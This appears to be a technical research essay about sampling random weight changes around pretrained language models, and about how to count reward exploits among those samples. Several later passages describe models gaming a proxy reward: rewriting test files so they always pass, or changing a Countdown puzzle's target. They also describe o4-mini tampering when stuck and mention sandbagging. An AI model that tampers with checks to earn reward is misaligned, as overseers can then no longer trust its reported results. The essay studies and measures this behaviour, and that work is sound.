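If exploits work the same way, the noise per weight, σ, matters more than the total distance. Suppose a model becomes an exploit once it moves more than 0.01 along one particular direction. At σ = 0.005, that happens in 2.3% of draws. Doubling σ raises the figure to 16%, and halving it lowers it to 0.003%. These rates don't depend on the number of weights if σ is fixed. But keeping the total distance fixed while going from a model with 0.5 billion weights to one with 7.6 billion would shrink the noise along that direction by a factor of nearly four.

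Liang and colleagues tested their idea on Qwen2.5 instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, using three sets of questions. For each combination of model, task and noise level, they scored 240 random changes and computed the expected improvement from picking the best of N. At small enough noise levels, the best of 30 changes beat the anchor at every model size, and the benefit of drawing more levelled off at around 30 to 40 regardless of size.

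The evidence is suggestive but indirect, because they did not measure the full range of curvatures. They also acknowledge that the best of N levels off for many distributions, so the lack of any shift with model size is more informative. Even so, the best of 30 can beat the anchor by luck if the changes merely reshuffle which questions the model gets right. Dailey and colleagues found that when they moved a model along a random line, much of the variation in its accuracy occurred over distances far smaller than the noise level, as such reshuffling would predict.

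Evolution strategies offer better evidence that most directions have little effect on a given reward. Late in the runs of Dailey and colleagues, all 30 altered copies usually scored worse than the current model, yet the weighted average of their changes improved it. This is the paradox of the title. Larger noise lowers all the scores, but the ranking still indicates which changes point in a better direction. Averaging then preserves the component along the gradient and shrinks the rest:

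irrelevant movement / useful movement ≈ √((D − 1)/N)

With D at 7 billion weights and N at 30 copies, the model moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the useful one. The formula for this ratio comes from a simplified model of the reward, but measurements by Hoy and colleagues support it. If nearly all movement is a random walk, the squared distance after T steps of size α should be α²TD/N. For their Countdown run, this predicts a distance of about 87 units, and they measured 87.28.

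In these runs, training continued to improve the model when essentially none of the sampled neighbours were better, so a solution density near zero doesn't rule out further improvement from training.

"Irrelevant" here means irrelevant to the reward. After evolution strategies had trained the model on all four tasks, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had dropped from 77.5% to 73.8%. The intended score could drop in the same way. For example, moving along one direction might make the model gradually replace single answers with short lists. Under the lenient grader, the proxy reward might then barely change while the intended score collapses. A list of directions that affect the reward could therefore omit some that matter for exploits.

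Weakly curved directions can also add up. In the model of Dailey and colleagues, noise changes the average score by

−(σ²/2) tr Q

where tr Q is the sum of the downward curvature over all directions. Millions of slight curvatures can thus lower the score as much as a few strong ones, which may explain why noise that was harmless around the starting model became damaging after training.

### Sampling some directions more than others

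Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prove in *HYPER-ES* that when noise is equal in all directions, even the sample best aligned with a given useful direction is almost perpendicular to it, for any practical number of samples. In a model with 7.6 billion weights, the closest of 5,000 random directions would typically be about 0.0025 degrees from perpendicular.

Their method therefore begins with a little training. For a model with half a billion weights, they ran GRPO with LoRA for seven steps on each of ten subsets of the data, which gave ten update directions. They then searched for the best combination of these directions, using two numbers per direction in each of 48 groups of weights, or 960 numbers in all. Across three small models and six maths tests, the method beat ordinary GRPO with LoRA by about 1% while using 10% fewer gradient updates.

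Random combinations of such directions would probably produce far more high-scoring models than full-model noise, and perhaps more exploits. But any subspace taken from training favours whatever the models had begun to learn in those runs. Adding directions from runs trained on honest solutions wouldn't remove this bias, because the exploit share would then depend on how many runs of each kind the experimenter included.

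The mapping from the 960 numbers to weight changes also distorts volume. One number in each pair passes through an S-shaped curve to set how much of an update the method discards at random, and the other passes through an exponential to set how strongly the method applies the rest. A Gaussian over these numbers is therefore not a Gaussian over weight changes, and because the discarding is random, the same 960 numbers can produce different models.

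An experimenter can still sample some directions more heavily and recover the original exploit volume, provided that the new distribution can reach every region the original one can. To do so, the experimenter weights each exploit by its density under the original distribution divided by its density under the new one. For example, if the noise level is raised from σ to 3σ along one suspected direction, a sample that moves a distance x along it has weight 3exp(−4x²/9σ²).

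Such corrections cannot estimate the full-space volume from samples drawn from a fixed subspace or from EGGROLL's rank-one changes. Full-space Gaussian noise has probability zero of landing in either set, so samples from one of these sets contain no information about models outside it.

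## What random sampling around pretrained models has found

Several groups have randomly sampled weights near those of pretrained language models. In the first large study, Gan and Isola found that random weight changes nearly always make small models worse but leave large ones about as good as before, and sometimes better. Later studies reproduced the gains but traced much of them to voting, selection and shifts in word choice. Gan and Isola themselves found that a large part of one gain came from corrected answer format. None of these groups set out to count exploits, but their results show how common high-scoring samples are and how often a high score has little to do with skill.

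### Solution density

Gan and Isola define the solution density of an anchor θ₀ as

density(m) = P( s(θ₀ + ε) ≥ s(θ₀) + m )

Here s is accuracy on a task, m is the margin by which the changed model must beat the anchor, and ε is independent Gaussian noise added to every weight, with a standard deviation of 0.005 in these measurements.

Gan and Isola measured this density around Qwen2.5 instruct models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They drew 500 random changes per model and counted how many matched or beat the anchor. The share rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest on GSM8K, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown. The share that gained at least five points also rose steadily with size. They picture small models as sitting on a peak of the accuracy landscape, and large ones in a valley with higher ground nearby.

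Each draw in this sampling moved all of the model's weights in a new random direction, so the 500 draws for the largest model came from a space of about 32 billion dimensions. The figures therefore don't carry over to a particular 13-number adapter, because the share of good models in its subspace can be much higher or lower.

The 64% and 60% densities are weaker evidence of improvement than they look, because with a margin of zero a copy only has to match the anchor to count. Suppose a change has no effect on skill but flips the result on 20 of 200 problems, with each flip equally likely to help or hurt. It will match or beat the anchor about 59% of the time, so we should expect a density of roughly 60% if random changes do a large model no harm on average. The same change would gain five points or more only about 2% of the time, so a density at that margin is better evidence of real improvement,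 as long as it is well above a few percent. The rise from 0% is unlikely to be luck, because noise of this size made all 500 copies of the smallest model worse at GSM8K, while most copies of the largest did at least as well as their anchor.

### Specialists or generalists

A changed model that beats the anchor on one task might be better at everything, or it might have traded one ability for another. To find out which, Gan and Isola scored 500 changed models on seven tasks: four kinds of maths problem, writing short Python programs, putting the sentences of a story in order, and classifying chemical reactions. They ranked the models on each task and computed

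spectral discordance = 1 − average correlation between the rankings of two tasks

A discordance of 0 means that the same models rank highest on every task, and a value of 1 means that a model's rank on one task does not predict its rank on another. With seven tasks the maximum is about 1.17, which would require models that do well on one task to do badly on the others. Discordance rose with model size, and Gan and Isola conclude that the neighbourhood of a large model contains many specialists.

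I would read this with some caution if the measure stood alone, since noise in the scores also pushes it towards 1.

If chance far outweighed the real differences between models, their ranks on different tasks would be unrelated even without any specialists. Noise may also explain part of the trend with size. In a small model, some changes do more damage than others, and the worst ones lower every score, which keeps the rankings correlated. Large models are damaged less, so chance accounts for more of the remaining differences. Splitting each task's problems in half would test this. A model is a real specialist if its rank on one half predicts its rank on the other half but not its rank on other tasks.

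A toy experiment by Gan and Isola suggests that useful variety comes from pretraining on varied data. They trained a small network to continue curves, then made 1,000 randomly changed copies and tested how each continued a straight line. Without pretraining, the changes hardly affected the predictions, and larger noise produced variety but no good continuations. After pretraining on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, the changed networks continued the line in many different ways, some of them accurate. After pretraining on lines alone, the network was already near perfect, and random changes brought no improvement. If language models work the same way, sampling will mostly find behaviours that pretraining has already made available, including any exploits among them.

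### RandOpt

Gan and Isola turned these observations into a training method, RandOpt:

1. Draw 5,000 random changes to the full set of weights, with noise of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Score each changed model on 200 problems from the task's training set.
3. Keep the 50 best.
4. For each test question, collect an answer from all 50 and return the most common one.

The method uses no gradients, and all 5,000 models can run at the same time. Gan and Isola compared it with GRPO, evolution strategies and PPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains a second network to predict rewards. All the methods had the same training compute. These are some of the test accuracies, in percent:

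| Method | Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-3B, Countdown | Olmo-3-7B, GSM8K | Olmo-3-7B, Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 79.8 | 10.0 | 82.9 | 64.8 |
| Unchanged model with voting | 82.5 | 12.8 | 81.4 | 66.8 |
| PPO | 83.1 | 35.3 | 88.4 | 69.0 |
| GRPO | 83.2 | 32.6 | 87.0 | 68.5 |
| Evolution strategies | 85.8 | 55.6 | 87.2 | 71.0 |
| RandOpt | 87.1 | 58.4 | 89.5 | 85.0 |
| Evolution strategies with voting | 87.9 | 61.9 | 90.2 | 75.6 |

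Both are instruct models. RandOpt did worse on some other tasks. With Olmo, for example, it scored 43.0% on the chemistry task, compared with 51.0% for GRPO.

The comparison favours RandOpt because it votes over 50 answers to each question at test time, while PPO and GRPO give one answer. When Gan and Isola also applied voting to the trained Olmo models, PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies all reached about 79% on Countdown. Voting takes a lot of compute, but one can train a single model on the ensemble's answers. For Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, the single model reached 84.3% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for the ensemble.

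RandOpt needs a capable pretrained model to sample around. On Countdown, accuracy stayed near zero at every model size without pretraining. With pretraining, RandOpt failed to improve the 0.1-billion-weight GPT-2 and helped only slightly at half a billion weights, but accuracy climbed quickly starting at about 1.5 billion weights. In the conference version of their abstract, Gan and Isola describe solutions as rare around "smaller or insufficiently trained models".

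### Single models gain much less than the vote

Exploit volume is a property of single models, and RandOpt's headline scores belong to ensembles. Cendra and colleagues reran RandOpt with 1,000 draws as a baseline for their own search method, and reported the best single model separately from the vote of the best 20. Their test accuracies, in percent, were:

| Task and model | Unchanged | Best single model | Vote of the best 20 |
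|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 12.2 | 14.6 | 36.0 |
| Countdown, 3B | 15.5 | 18.9 | 50.1 |
| GSM8K, 0.5B | 43.8 | 44.0 | 47.1 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 61.5 | 66.1 | 72.4 |
| MATH500, 1.5B | 41.0 | 39.8 | 53.6 |

On Countdown with the 3-billion-weight model, the best of 1,000 changes added about 3 points and the vote added about 35. On MATH500, the selected model was slightly worse than the anchor, yet the vote gained almost 13 points. An ensemble can therefore do very well even if none of its members is much better than the anchor.

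Dufour and colleagues then asked how much of the gain requires changing the weights. They first ran the released RandOpt code on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Final accuracies were within 3.7 points of the published ones on six tasks and 6.8 points higher on Countdown, so the effect is reproducible. The size of the gain was less consistent with the published results. On GSM8K, for example, it was 2.1 points, while Gan and Isola had reported 6.6.

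Next, Dufour and colleagues left the model unchanged, sampled 50 answers per question with moderate randomness, and took the most common answer. This scored 92.1% on Countdown, slightly above the 91.7% they got from RandOpt with 5,000 draws. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for voting with the same unchanged model, so their comparison apparently understated how well voting works. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, voting alone peaked at 34.3%, below RandOpt's 37.4%. Dufour and colleagues think selection matters more for weak models because their unfiltered answers are too unreliable to vote on.

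### Nudging word choice instead of weights

In the most telling experiment of Dufour and colleagues, every weight stayed frozen. They drew one random number for each token in the vocabulary and added it to that token's score whenever the model chose its next token. For a given copy of the model, the numbers stayed the same at every position and for every question. If p(v) is the model's usual probability for token v, the altered probability is proportional to

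p(v) exp(σεᵥ)

where εᵥ is the token's random number and σ sets the strength. Each copy thus has fixed likes and dislikes among tokens, and always picks its top choice. The rest of the procedure was the same as in RandOpt.

With 1,000 draws and 50 voters, token nudges raised Olmo's accuracy on MATH500 from 63.3% to 81.3%, while 1,000 full weight changes raised it to 74.7%. Across 28 pairs of model and task, with 5,000 draws each, the two methods showed no statistically significant difference in 22. Token nudges were better in three and worse in three. Changing the weights of a single block also recovered much of the gain on Countdown, and adding noise to any one component of the first block recovered at least 85% of that gain.

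Dufour and colleagues think small weight changes act mainly through the scores of the next tokens. To test this, they used a linear approximation to predict the shifts in those scores and checked whether the predicted shifts reproduced the changes in the model's top choice. The approximation reproduced 89.7% of these changes at noise of 0.001, 47.2% at 0.004, and 25.3% at 0.006.

These last two figures limit the scope of the criticism. RandOpt used noise of 0.001 to 0.003, but the solution density measurements used 0.005, where the linear approximation largely fails, at least in Olmo. The experiments also only went up to 7 billion weights, while the highest densities were at 32 billion. Dufour and colleagues say they haven't ruled out useful structure in weight space, but they have shown that RandOpt's success is poor evidence for it.

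The result has the opposite implication for counting exploits. An exploit made of habits, such as writing long lists, may need little more than a lasting preference for some tokens over others, and random weight changes produce many such preferences.

### What a higher score can consist of

Gan and Isola broke down RandOpt's improvement on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using 3,000 draws and 50 voters. A strict checker marked an answer wrong if it didn't follow the required marker, even if the number was right. The ensemble scored 86.7% on 1,319 test problems. That score includes 19.0 points from problems the unchanged model had solved but written in the wrong format, and 12.3 points from problems it had got wrong. About three fifths of the newly accepted answers were therefore format corrections. The ensemble also got 0.7% of problems wrong that the unchanged model had got right. GRPO's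 improvement also came largely from fixing the format.

These figures imply that the unchanged model scored about 56% under the strict checker, far below the 79.8% in the main comparison. So the same method appears to gain about 31 points under the strict checker but only 7 in the main comparison. Any solution density with a fixed margin must also depend on the checker, because under a strict one, thousands of random changes can "improve" the model by fixing the format of its answers.

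The 12.3 points don't measure skill alone either, because they come from comparing one answer from the unchanged model with a vote of 50 models, and voting by itself corrects some wrong answers. Finding out how many individual models became better at maths would require grading each one separately with a checker that ignores format.

The chemistry task comes close to showing an exploit. The model must sort reactions into ten classes, and always guessing the most common class scores 31.9%. Dufour and colleagues found that RandOpt raised Qwen2.5-1.5B to 24.9% by giving the most common class in 76% of cases. This was far above the score from voting with the unchanged model, but still below the score from giving that class every time. On Olmo, token nudges had higher plain accuracy than weight changes (42.7% against 39.4%) but lower balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight (26.7%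 against 29.7%). If plain accuracy is the proxy reward and balanced accuracy the intended criterion, selection on the proxy favoured the method that did worse on the intended criterion.

Gan and Isola give an even plainer example with a model that generates images. They applied random changes to the model, had GPT-5.2 score the resulting pictures for blueness, and kept the changes that scored best. The changed models produced bluer pictures of whatever the prompt described. The definition of solution density counts such models in the neighbourhood as "experts", even though making pictures bluer is not a skill in the usual sense.

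They also considered whether the models had been *sandbagging*, or performing below their ability because of something in their training. Random noise can disrupt this behavior. They think this explanation is unlikely because RandOpt also worked on the base version of Olmo-3-7B, whose training data and methods are public. RandOpt raised that model's Countdown score from 9.8% to 30.2%.

### Luck in the selection

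RandOpt selects models on training problems and tests them on separate ones, so its published accuracies don't come from the problems used for selection. But the selection scores are unreliable. If 5,000 changes to a model each flipped 20 of 200 results at random without affecting skill, the highest-scoring one would appear to gain about eight percentage points.

Cendra and colleagues saw inflation of this size in their surrogate-guided GSM8K run, where the accuracy gap between the selection problems and others from the same pool grew from about one point for the worst candidates to eight for the best. Using 1,000 selection problems instead of 200 raised final accuracy from about 68.2% to 70.6% in the weakest of nine runs and from 71.0% to 73.5% in the strongest. On MATH500 with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the two search methods with the highest selection scores had the lowest test scores.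 When the models near the pretrained one offer little real improvement, a more effective search mainly finds candidates that scored well on the selection problems by chance.

The same problem affects any study that counts rare high scorers. If one model in 1,000 truly passes a reward cutoff and another ten pass by chance, then ten of the eleven apparent successes are false, and an exploit share computed from all eleven mostly describes models that passed by chance. Retesting on fresh problems removes most of these false successes.

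### Sampling in a few directions

There is much less evidence about random sampling in small subspaces. As a control for their guided search, Cendra and colleagues drew 200 random changes from a 64-dimensional subspace and compared them with 200 draws from the full space. For the 1.5-billion-weight model, the best subspace draw averaged 62.5% on GSM8K and 13.2% on Countdown, while the best full-space draw averaged 65.8% and 14.0%. Most of these differences are small compared with the spread between runs, so they are consistent with random subspaces matching the full space on average.

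In *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Lžičař tested whether good models are easy to find by searching a few directions within a span of at most eight dimensions. The tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown. All methods had the same total number of queries, and each had to choose its model before seeing any test results. Fixed low-dimensional searches beat the selected full-space changes in two of the four evaluation windows and did worse in the other two. The results looked stronger when models were chosen by their test scores, but this isn't possible in practice.

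Lžičař concludes that the audit supports using small subspaces to probe the neighbourhood, but not the idea of a single core of useful directions identifiable from the reward, or the claim that small searches need fewer queries. Eight dimensions are few enough for a coarse grid of 6,561 models, so a tie or better is encouraging. But four comparisons on one task aren't enough to establish whether the tie is real, and the winner depended on how the method selected its model.

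### Which behaviours random changes hit

Gröger and colleagues repeated the search on 18 models with a stricter definition of success. For each model and noise level, they drew 300 random changes, scored them on 32 problems, and retested the best 20 on 64 new ones. A changed model counted as an expert if it still wrote fluently and beat the anchor by at least 10 points on the new problems. They chose the noise level for each run using the results of other runs.

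On GSM8K, the search found experts in 12 of the 18 models, and on average 20% of the retested models qualified. The share was 87% for both Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3.5-9B, 12% for the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.6, and at most 3% for ten of the models. Luck could explain the lowest shares, because a change that flips 13 of the 64 results at random will gain the required seven problems about 5% of the time. That leaves eight models with clear evidence of experts. Size alone doesn't predict which models these are, although a 10-point gain is harder for a model that already solves most of the problems.

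Gröger and colleagues then searched for nine other behaviours, including answering in French, writing like a pirate, using bullet points, copying the input and applying a letter cipher. For each behaviour, they had already trained a shift adapter, which adds one constant vector per layer. They measured the width of the region around each adapter by rescaling and rotating its vectors and recording how often at least half of the trained effect remained.

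Random search found experts for only 12 of the 162 model-behaviour pairs. All 12 involved bullet points, copying, or a conditional form of copying. The search found no experts in the narrowest quarter of the regions, and it succeeded for 3%, 10% and 17% of pairs in the successively wider quarters. Among the eight models with any expert, the rank correlation between a region's width and the share of experts was 0.43. The French, pirate and "grumpy critic" behaviours had the narrowest regions, and the search found no experts for them in any model.

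This agrees with the geometric picture, in which a random search is more likely to hit a wide region. The match is loose, however, because the researchers measured width among changes to the model's hidden states, while the search changed its weights. Wide regions also tended to belong to behaviours that the trained adapter produced strongly. For the grumpy critic, the trained effect averaged only 0.19, and a random change needed a gain of 0.10 to count as an expert, so half the trained effect wouldn't have been enough.

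The failure to find French is the more informative one. The trained adapter's average effect was 0.43, so a weaker version could also have qualified, and training found that adapter in 200 steps. Training can therefore easily reach a model that answers in French from the anchor, but 300 random changes at each noise level didn't produce one. The same search would count zero for an exploit with an equally narrow region, even though training could find it within minutes.

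## Counting exploits among the samples

Nobody appears to have published a count of reward exploits among random weight changes to a pretrained model, though the search for one covered preprints and not blogs or forums. The rest of this section therefore describes how such a count could be done, using invented numbers in the worked examples.

The closest published evidence concerns trained models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for giving answers as short as the shortest correct one. The reward ignored whether the answer was right, so for a question about primary colours, any three characters scored as well as "Red". Models trained using GRPO with little or no penalty for drifting from the starting model sometimes ended up writing short strings of nonsense symbols. Evolution strategies reached similar rewards without a penalty,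 and Qiu and colleagues saw no such behaviour in those runs.

Evolution strategies raise the average reward over a cloud of altered models, and Qiu and colleagues argue that an exploit usually doesn't have many other high-scoring models around it. If they are right, exploits of this kind fill little of the weight space, but they didn't test this. Each run scored 30 altered copies per step for 1,000 steps, or about 30,000 models. Checking those models' answers for correctness would have given a count of exploits, although nearly all of the models were sampled around weights that training had already changed.

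### Tasks that supply both scores

Counting exploits requires a task with a flawed proxy reward and an intended criterion that can be checked easily and reliably. Ordinary maths grading is a poor choice because the reward and the criterion are nearly the same. Its flaws can also be hard to exploit. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a grader that accepts answers off by one whenever the correct value is at least 10,000, because its tolerance grows with the size of the number. A model would have to nearly solve the problem to benefit from this flaw.

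*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds a more suitable task from the Countdown number puzzle. The prompt contains two short Python files. One lists the numbers and the target, with a blank for the expression, and the other contains the test. The model returns edited versions of both files. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes, while the true reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original puzzle.

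A model can therefore earn the proxy reward without solving the given puzzle, by rewriting the test to always pass or by changing the puzzle. Given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, one trained model wrote 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 and changed the target to 175. The exploit harms nobody, and both scores take very little computation. Running 5,000 models on 200 puzzles each, with answers of up to 2,048 tokens, would take about 16 minutes on Gan and Isola's cluster.

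In the same study, Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models by reinforcement learning on the proxy reward, and two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to tamper with the files. Either would be a good anchor because training can reach an exploit from it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to tamper only after supervised fine-tuning on about 15,600 examples, of which 1.2% contained tampering. An experimenter could count exploits around that model before and after the fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B would be a useful contrast, since it hardly ever tampered even after the same fine-tuning.

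*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) instead plants the exploits. It wraps an existing game in a mock file system that contains, for example, a hidden file with the solution. A program flags any model that opens the file. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does the same for tasks in a computer terminal. The flags are reliable, but they only cover the planted exploits. A model that opens the file might have been able to solve the task without it, so the flag alone isn't enough as an intended criterion.

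Another advantage of freshly generated puzzles is that the model can't have memorized them. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. An intended criterion based on such problems would partly measure memory.

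### The counting procedure

Once the experimenter has chosen the anchor, the reference distribution and the radius, the count has seven steps.

1. **Score the anchor.** Use the exact prompt, graders and answer limit that the samples will get. Let every model always pick its most likely token, as Qiu and colleagues did, so that differences in score come from the weights and not from chance in the sampling of answers.
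2. **Fix both cutoffs before looking at any sample.** The intended cutoff c should be well below the reward cutoff r. If both were 85%, a model that passed 170 of 200 tests and solved 169 puzzles would count as an exploit because of a single problem.
3. **Score every sample on both criteria, using the same answers.** Keep the results for each problem as well as the averages. Record crashes and timeouts of the grading program separately, as *Where the Verifier Fails* does, because a crash isn't a judgement that the answer was wrong.
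4. **Sort the samples into four cells,** according to whether each one passes the reward cutoff and whether it passes the intended cutoff.
5. **Retest on fresh problems.** This should include all the samples with a high proxy reward and a random selection of those that fell short.
6. **Read a random subset of answers by hand.** Take some from the apparent exploits and some from the apparently honest models, since the automatic check can be wrong in both directions.
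7. **Close the loophole and run the apparent exploits again.** In Countdown-Code, this means grading only the expression, against the original puzzle and a clean copy of the test. A model that relied on tampering should lose most of its reward.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends this last step for reports of exploit rates. It also recommends stating the unit of analysis, whether the model could see the tests or scoring code, the number of independent runs, and the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit.

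Averages can hide tampering, so the results for individual problems matter. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses Countdown-Code and measures reward hacking as the gap between the proxy reward and the true reward. Suppose a model passes 10 puzzles by tampering, and solves another 10 but accidentally breaks the test file, so those solutions fail. The gap is zero, although the model tampered successfully 10 times.

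Its true reward may also miss some exploits, because it runs the model's solution file against a clean test file. If the clean test takes the target from the solution file, a model can still pass by changing the target. In Khalifa and colleagues' study, every exploit by the trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct changed the target, while nearly every exploit by the fine-tuned and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test. An intended criterion that missed changed targets would have detected none of the smaller model's exploits.

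Even with an exact check, some answers are worth reading by hand. Khalifa and colleagues define the true reward as requiring the expression to equal the target exactly, but the original test allows an error of 0.00001. In Python, 7/25*100 evaluates to 28.000000000000004, so a correct answer like this would pass the test, fail the true reward, and look like tampering. Reading a few flagged answers would reveal the mistake, and giving both checks the same tolerance would fix it.

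### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter draws 5,000 samples around an anchor that scores 80% on both criteria. The reward cutoff is 85% and the intended cutoff is 60%. These invented results fill the four cells:

| | Passes intended criterion | Fails intended criterion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High proxy reward | 340 | 60 | 400 |
| Low proxy reward | 2,600 | 2,000 | 4,600 |
| Total | 2,940 | 2,060 | 5,000 |

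With 60 exploits, the exploit volume is 60/5,000, or 1.2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.9% to 1.5%. The exploit share is 60/400, or 15%, with an interval of about 11.5% to 18.5%.

Neither figure uses the bottom row, but it helps to interpret them. Most of the 2,600 models on the left are probably ordinary neighbours of the anchor that solve between 60% and 85% of the problems. If some of them solve more than 85%, the proxy gives good models low scores, and the share is higher than it would be under a fairer grader. When the intended criterion takes a lot of resources to evaluate, a random sample of the low scorers is enough to check this.

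The share can also change sharply with the reward cutoff. If all 60 exploits score nearly 100% while the other models cluster around 87%, exploits make up only 15% of the 400 models but all of the top 50 by proxy reward. An ensemble of those 50, chosen the way RandOpt does it, would contain only exploits. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) therefore treats selection, like weight updates, as a source of reward hacking in its own right. Reporting the share at several values of r would show how much it depends on the cutoff.

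### Luck in the scores

On 200 problems, a model with a true accuracy of 80% gets a score with a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 2.8 points

About 4% of such models will therefore score at least 85% by luck. If nearly all of the 5,000 samples were no better than the anchor, about 190 of them would still appear five points better.

In the worked example, as many as 190 of the 400 high scorers could have scored high by luck. Since these models behave like the anchor, they would pass the intended criterion and count as honest. Without them, the exploit share would be 60 out of 210, or 29% instead of 15%. Lucky scores can therefore make a neighbourhood look safer than it is.

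This calculation also assumes that the experimenter knows the anchor's accuracy exactly. If the 80% were an estimate from a different set of 200 problems, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of 4 points. About 11% of the unimproved samples, or 530 of 5,000, would then appear five points better.

Giving the anchor and the samples the same problems removes part of this error, because a hard problem tends to lower both scores. The standard error of the difference becomes

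√( 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) / n )

where p is the accuracy of both models, n is the number of problems, and ρ is the correlation between their results, problem by problem. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, provide a guide to ρ. They added a random change to Qwen2.5 models and subtracted the same change, then compared the two resulting models on GSM8K. The correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.62.

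If ρ is 0.6, the standard error is 2.5 points, and about 120 unimproved samples would appear to be five points better. The true correlation between a sample and the anchor is probably higher than Cho and Han's figures, because their two models are twice as far from each other as either is from the anchor. If ρ is 0.9, the standard error falls to 1.3 points, and we should expect fewer than one in 5,000 unimproved samples to appear that much better. To benefit from pairing, the experimenter has to set the reward cutoff as a margin, such as five points, over the anchor's score on the same problems.

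If 190 models that had passed by chance were retested, about seven would pass again on 200 new problems, and almost certainly none would pass on 1,000. Retesting all 400 high scorers on 1,000 problems takes 400,000 answers, compared with a million for the first round. Both scores should come from the new answers. In the first round, chance affects both scores together, so a favourable set of problems can also lift an exploit over the intended cutoff.

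The new problems also have to be as hard as the old ones. Cendra and colleagues evaluated the 200 candidates from a GSM8K search and found that accuracy was consistently about ten points lower on the test set than on a validation set, which they attribute to a difference in difficulty. If an experimenter chose models on the easier problems and retested them on the harder ones with the same fixed cutoff, most of the good models would fail. Retesting the anchor too makes such a difference visible.

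Retesting only the high scorers makes the count too low, because some good models score below the cutoff by chance in the first round. A model whose true score is exactly at the cutoff will miss it about half the time. Suppose 1,000 models fell just short, the experimenter retests a random 100 of them, and three pass. Each of the three represents ten models, so the estimate should include about 30 that the first round missed.

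### Coarse and sparse rewards

When each problem is marked right or wrong, scores on 20 problems move in steps of five points, and a model with a true accuracy of 80% has a 22% chance of scoring exactly 80%. The choice between "at least 80%" and "more than 80%" as the cutoff therefore affects many models. With 200 problems, the chance of scoring exactly 80% falls to 7%.

Coarse scores can also make different models indistinguishable. Cho and Han studied this problem in evolution strategies, which use the difference in reward between two opposite weight changes to decide which way to move. If both models solve the same number of problems, the pair gives no information about the better direction. For a batch of B problems, Cho and Han derive an approximate probability of such a tie:

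q ≈ 1 / √( 4πB p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) )

Here p is the starting model's accuracy and ρ is again the correlation between the two models' results. Ties are rarer with more problems and more common when p is near 0% or 100% or when ρ is high.

The formula was tested on Qwen2.5 instruct models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using 200 pairs of changes and batches of 4 to 32 GSM8K problems. Its predictions were off by two percentage points on average. Between 35% and 50% of pairs tied on batches of four problems, compared with 13% to 14% on batches of 32, so at least half of the pairs were informative even with the smallest batch. These models already solve 31% to 64% of the problems, which is a favourable case for a right-or-wrong reward.

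Sparser rewards leave most samples uninformative. Consider a long task on which both models succeed only once in 1,000 attempts. On 200 such tasks, 82% of models would score zero, and if successes were independent, about 70% of pairs would tie. With four tasks, more than 99% would. (The formula doesn't work in this range, where it can even give probabilities above 1.)

Ties don't bias an exploit count, since a model with no successes is a low scorer anyway. But 5,000 zeros give only an upper bound on the volume and don't show which samples came closest to an exploit. A finer score can help, such as the log-probability that a model gives to the correct answer, which almost never ties because it changes continuously with the weights. An experimenter could also record the probability that each sample gives to a known tampering answer. This could guide further sampling but not replace the count,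 because a model might become more likely to write that answer without ever tampering in practice.

Rescaling can remove information too. Some versions of evolution strategies subtract the average from the reward differences in each step and divide by their standard deviation. Cho and Han show that with only two pairs, the rescaled values are the same whether the gap between the two differences is tiny or large. In their experiments, training with two pairs collapsed with this rescaling but not without it. Both cutoffs in an exploit count should likewise apply to raw scores, because a rescaled score depends on which other models are in the batch.

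### Samples that are hard to classify

Many exploits will be partial. In the worked example, a model that passes 88% of the tests, 64% by solving the puzzle and 24% by tampering, would count as honest because it clears the intended cutoff of 60%. With a cutoff of 70%, it would count as an exploit. A histogram of how often each high scorer tampers avoids relying on a single arbitrary cutoff. If most models tamper either almost always or almost never, the choice of cutoff hardly matters.

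A single model's tampering rate is easy to confuse with exploit volume, which measures how common exploiting models are near an anchor. *EvalSafetyGap* cites exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning, but neither figure measures exploit volume. A model's rate can also depend on how it picks its tokens. The Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model that Khalifa and colleagues trained tampered in 96.3% of cases when it always chose the most likely token, and in 85.0% with ordinary random sampling.

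Some exploits appear only on certain prompts. Khalifa and colleagues generated their fine-tuning examples with OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally tampered when it couldn't find a solution. A sample that did the same would show no tampering on easy puzzles. The experimenter can group the puzzles by difficulty and report tampering for each group.

Puzzles with no solution are even more revealing, because any pass must involve an exploit. Khalifa and colleagues cite ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks built on this principle. A short program can confirm that a Countdown puzzle has no solution by trying every expression. Results on these puzzles should stay separate from the main count, because a model that tampers only when the task is impossible may never do so in normal training.

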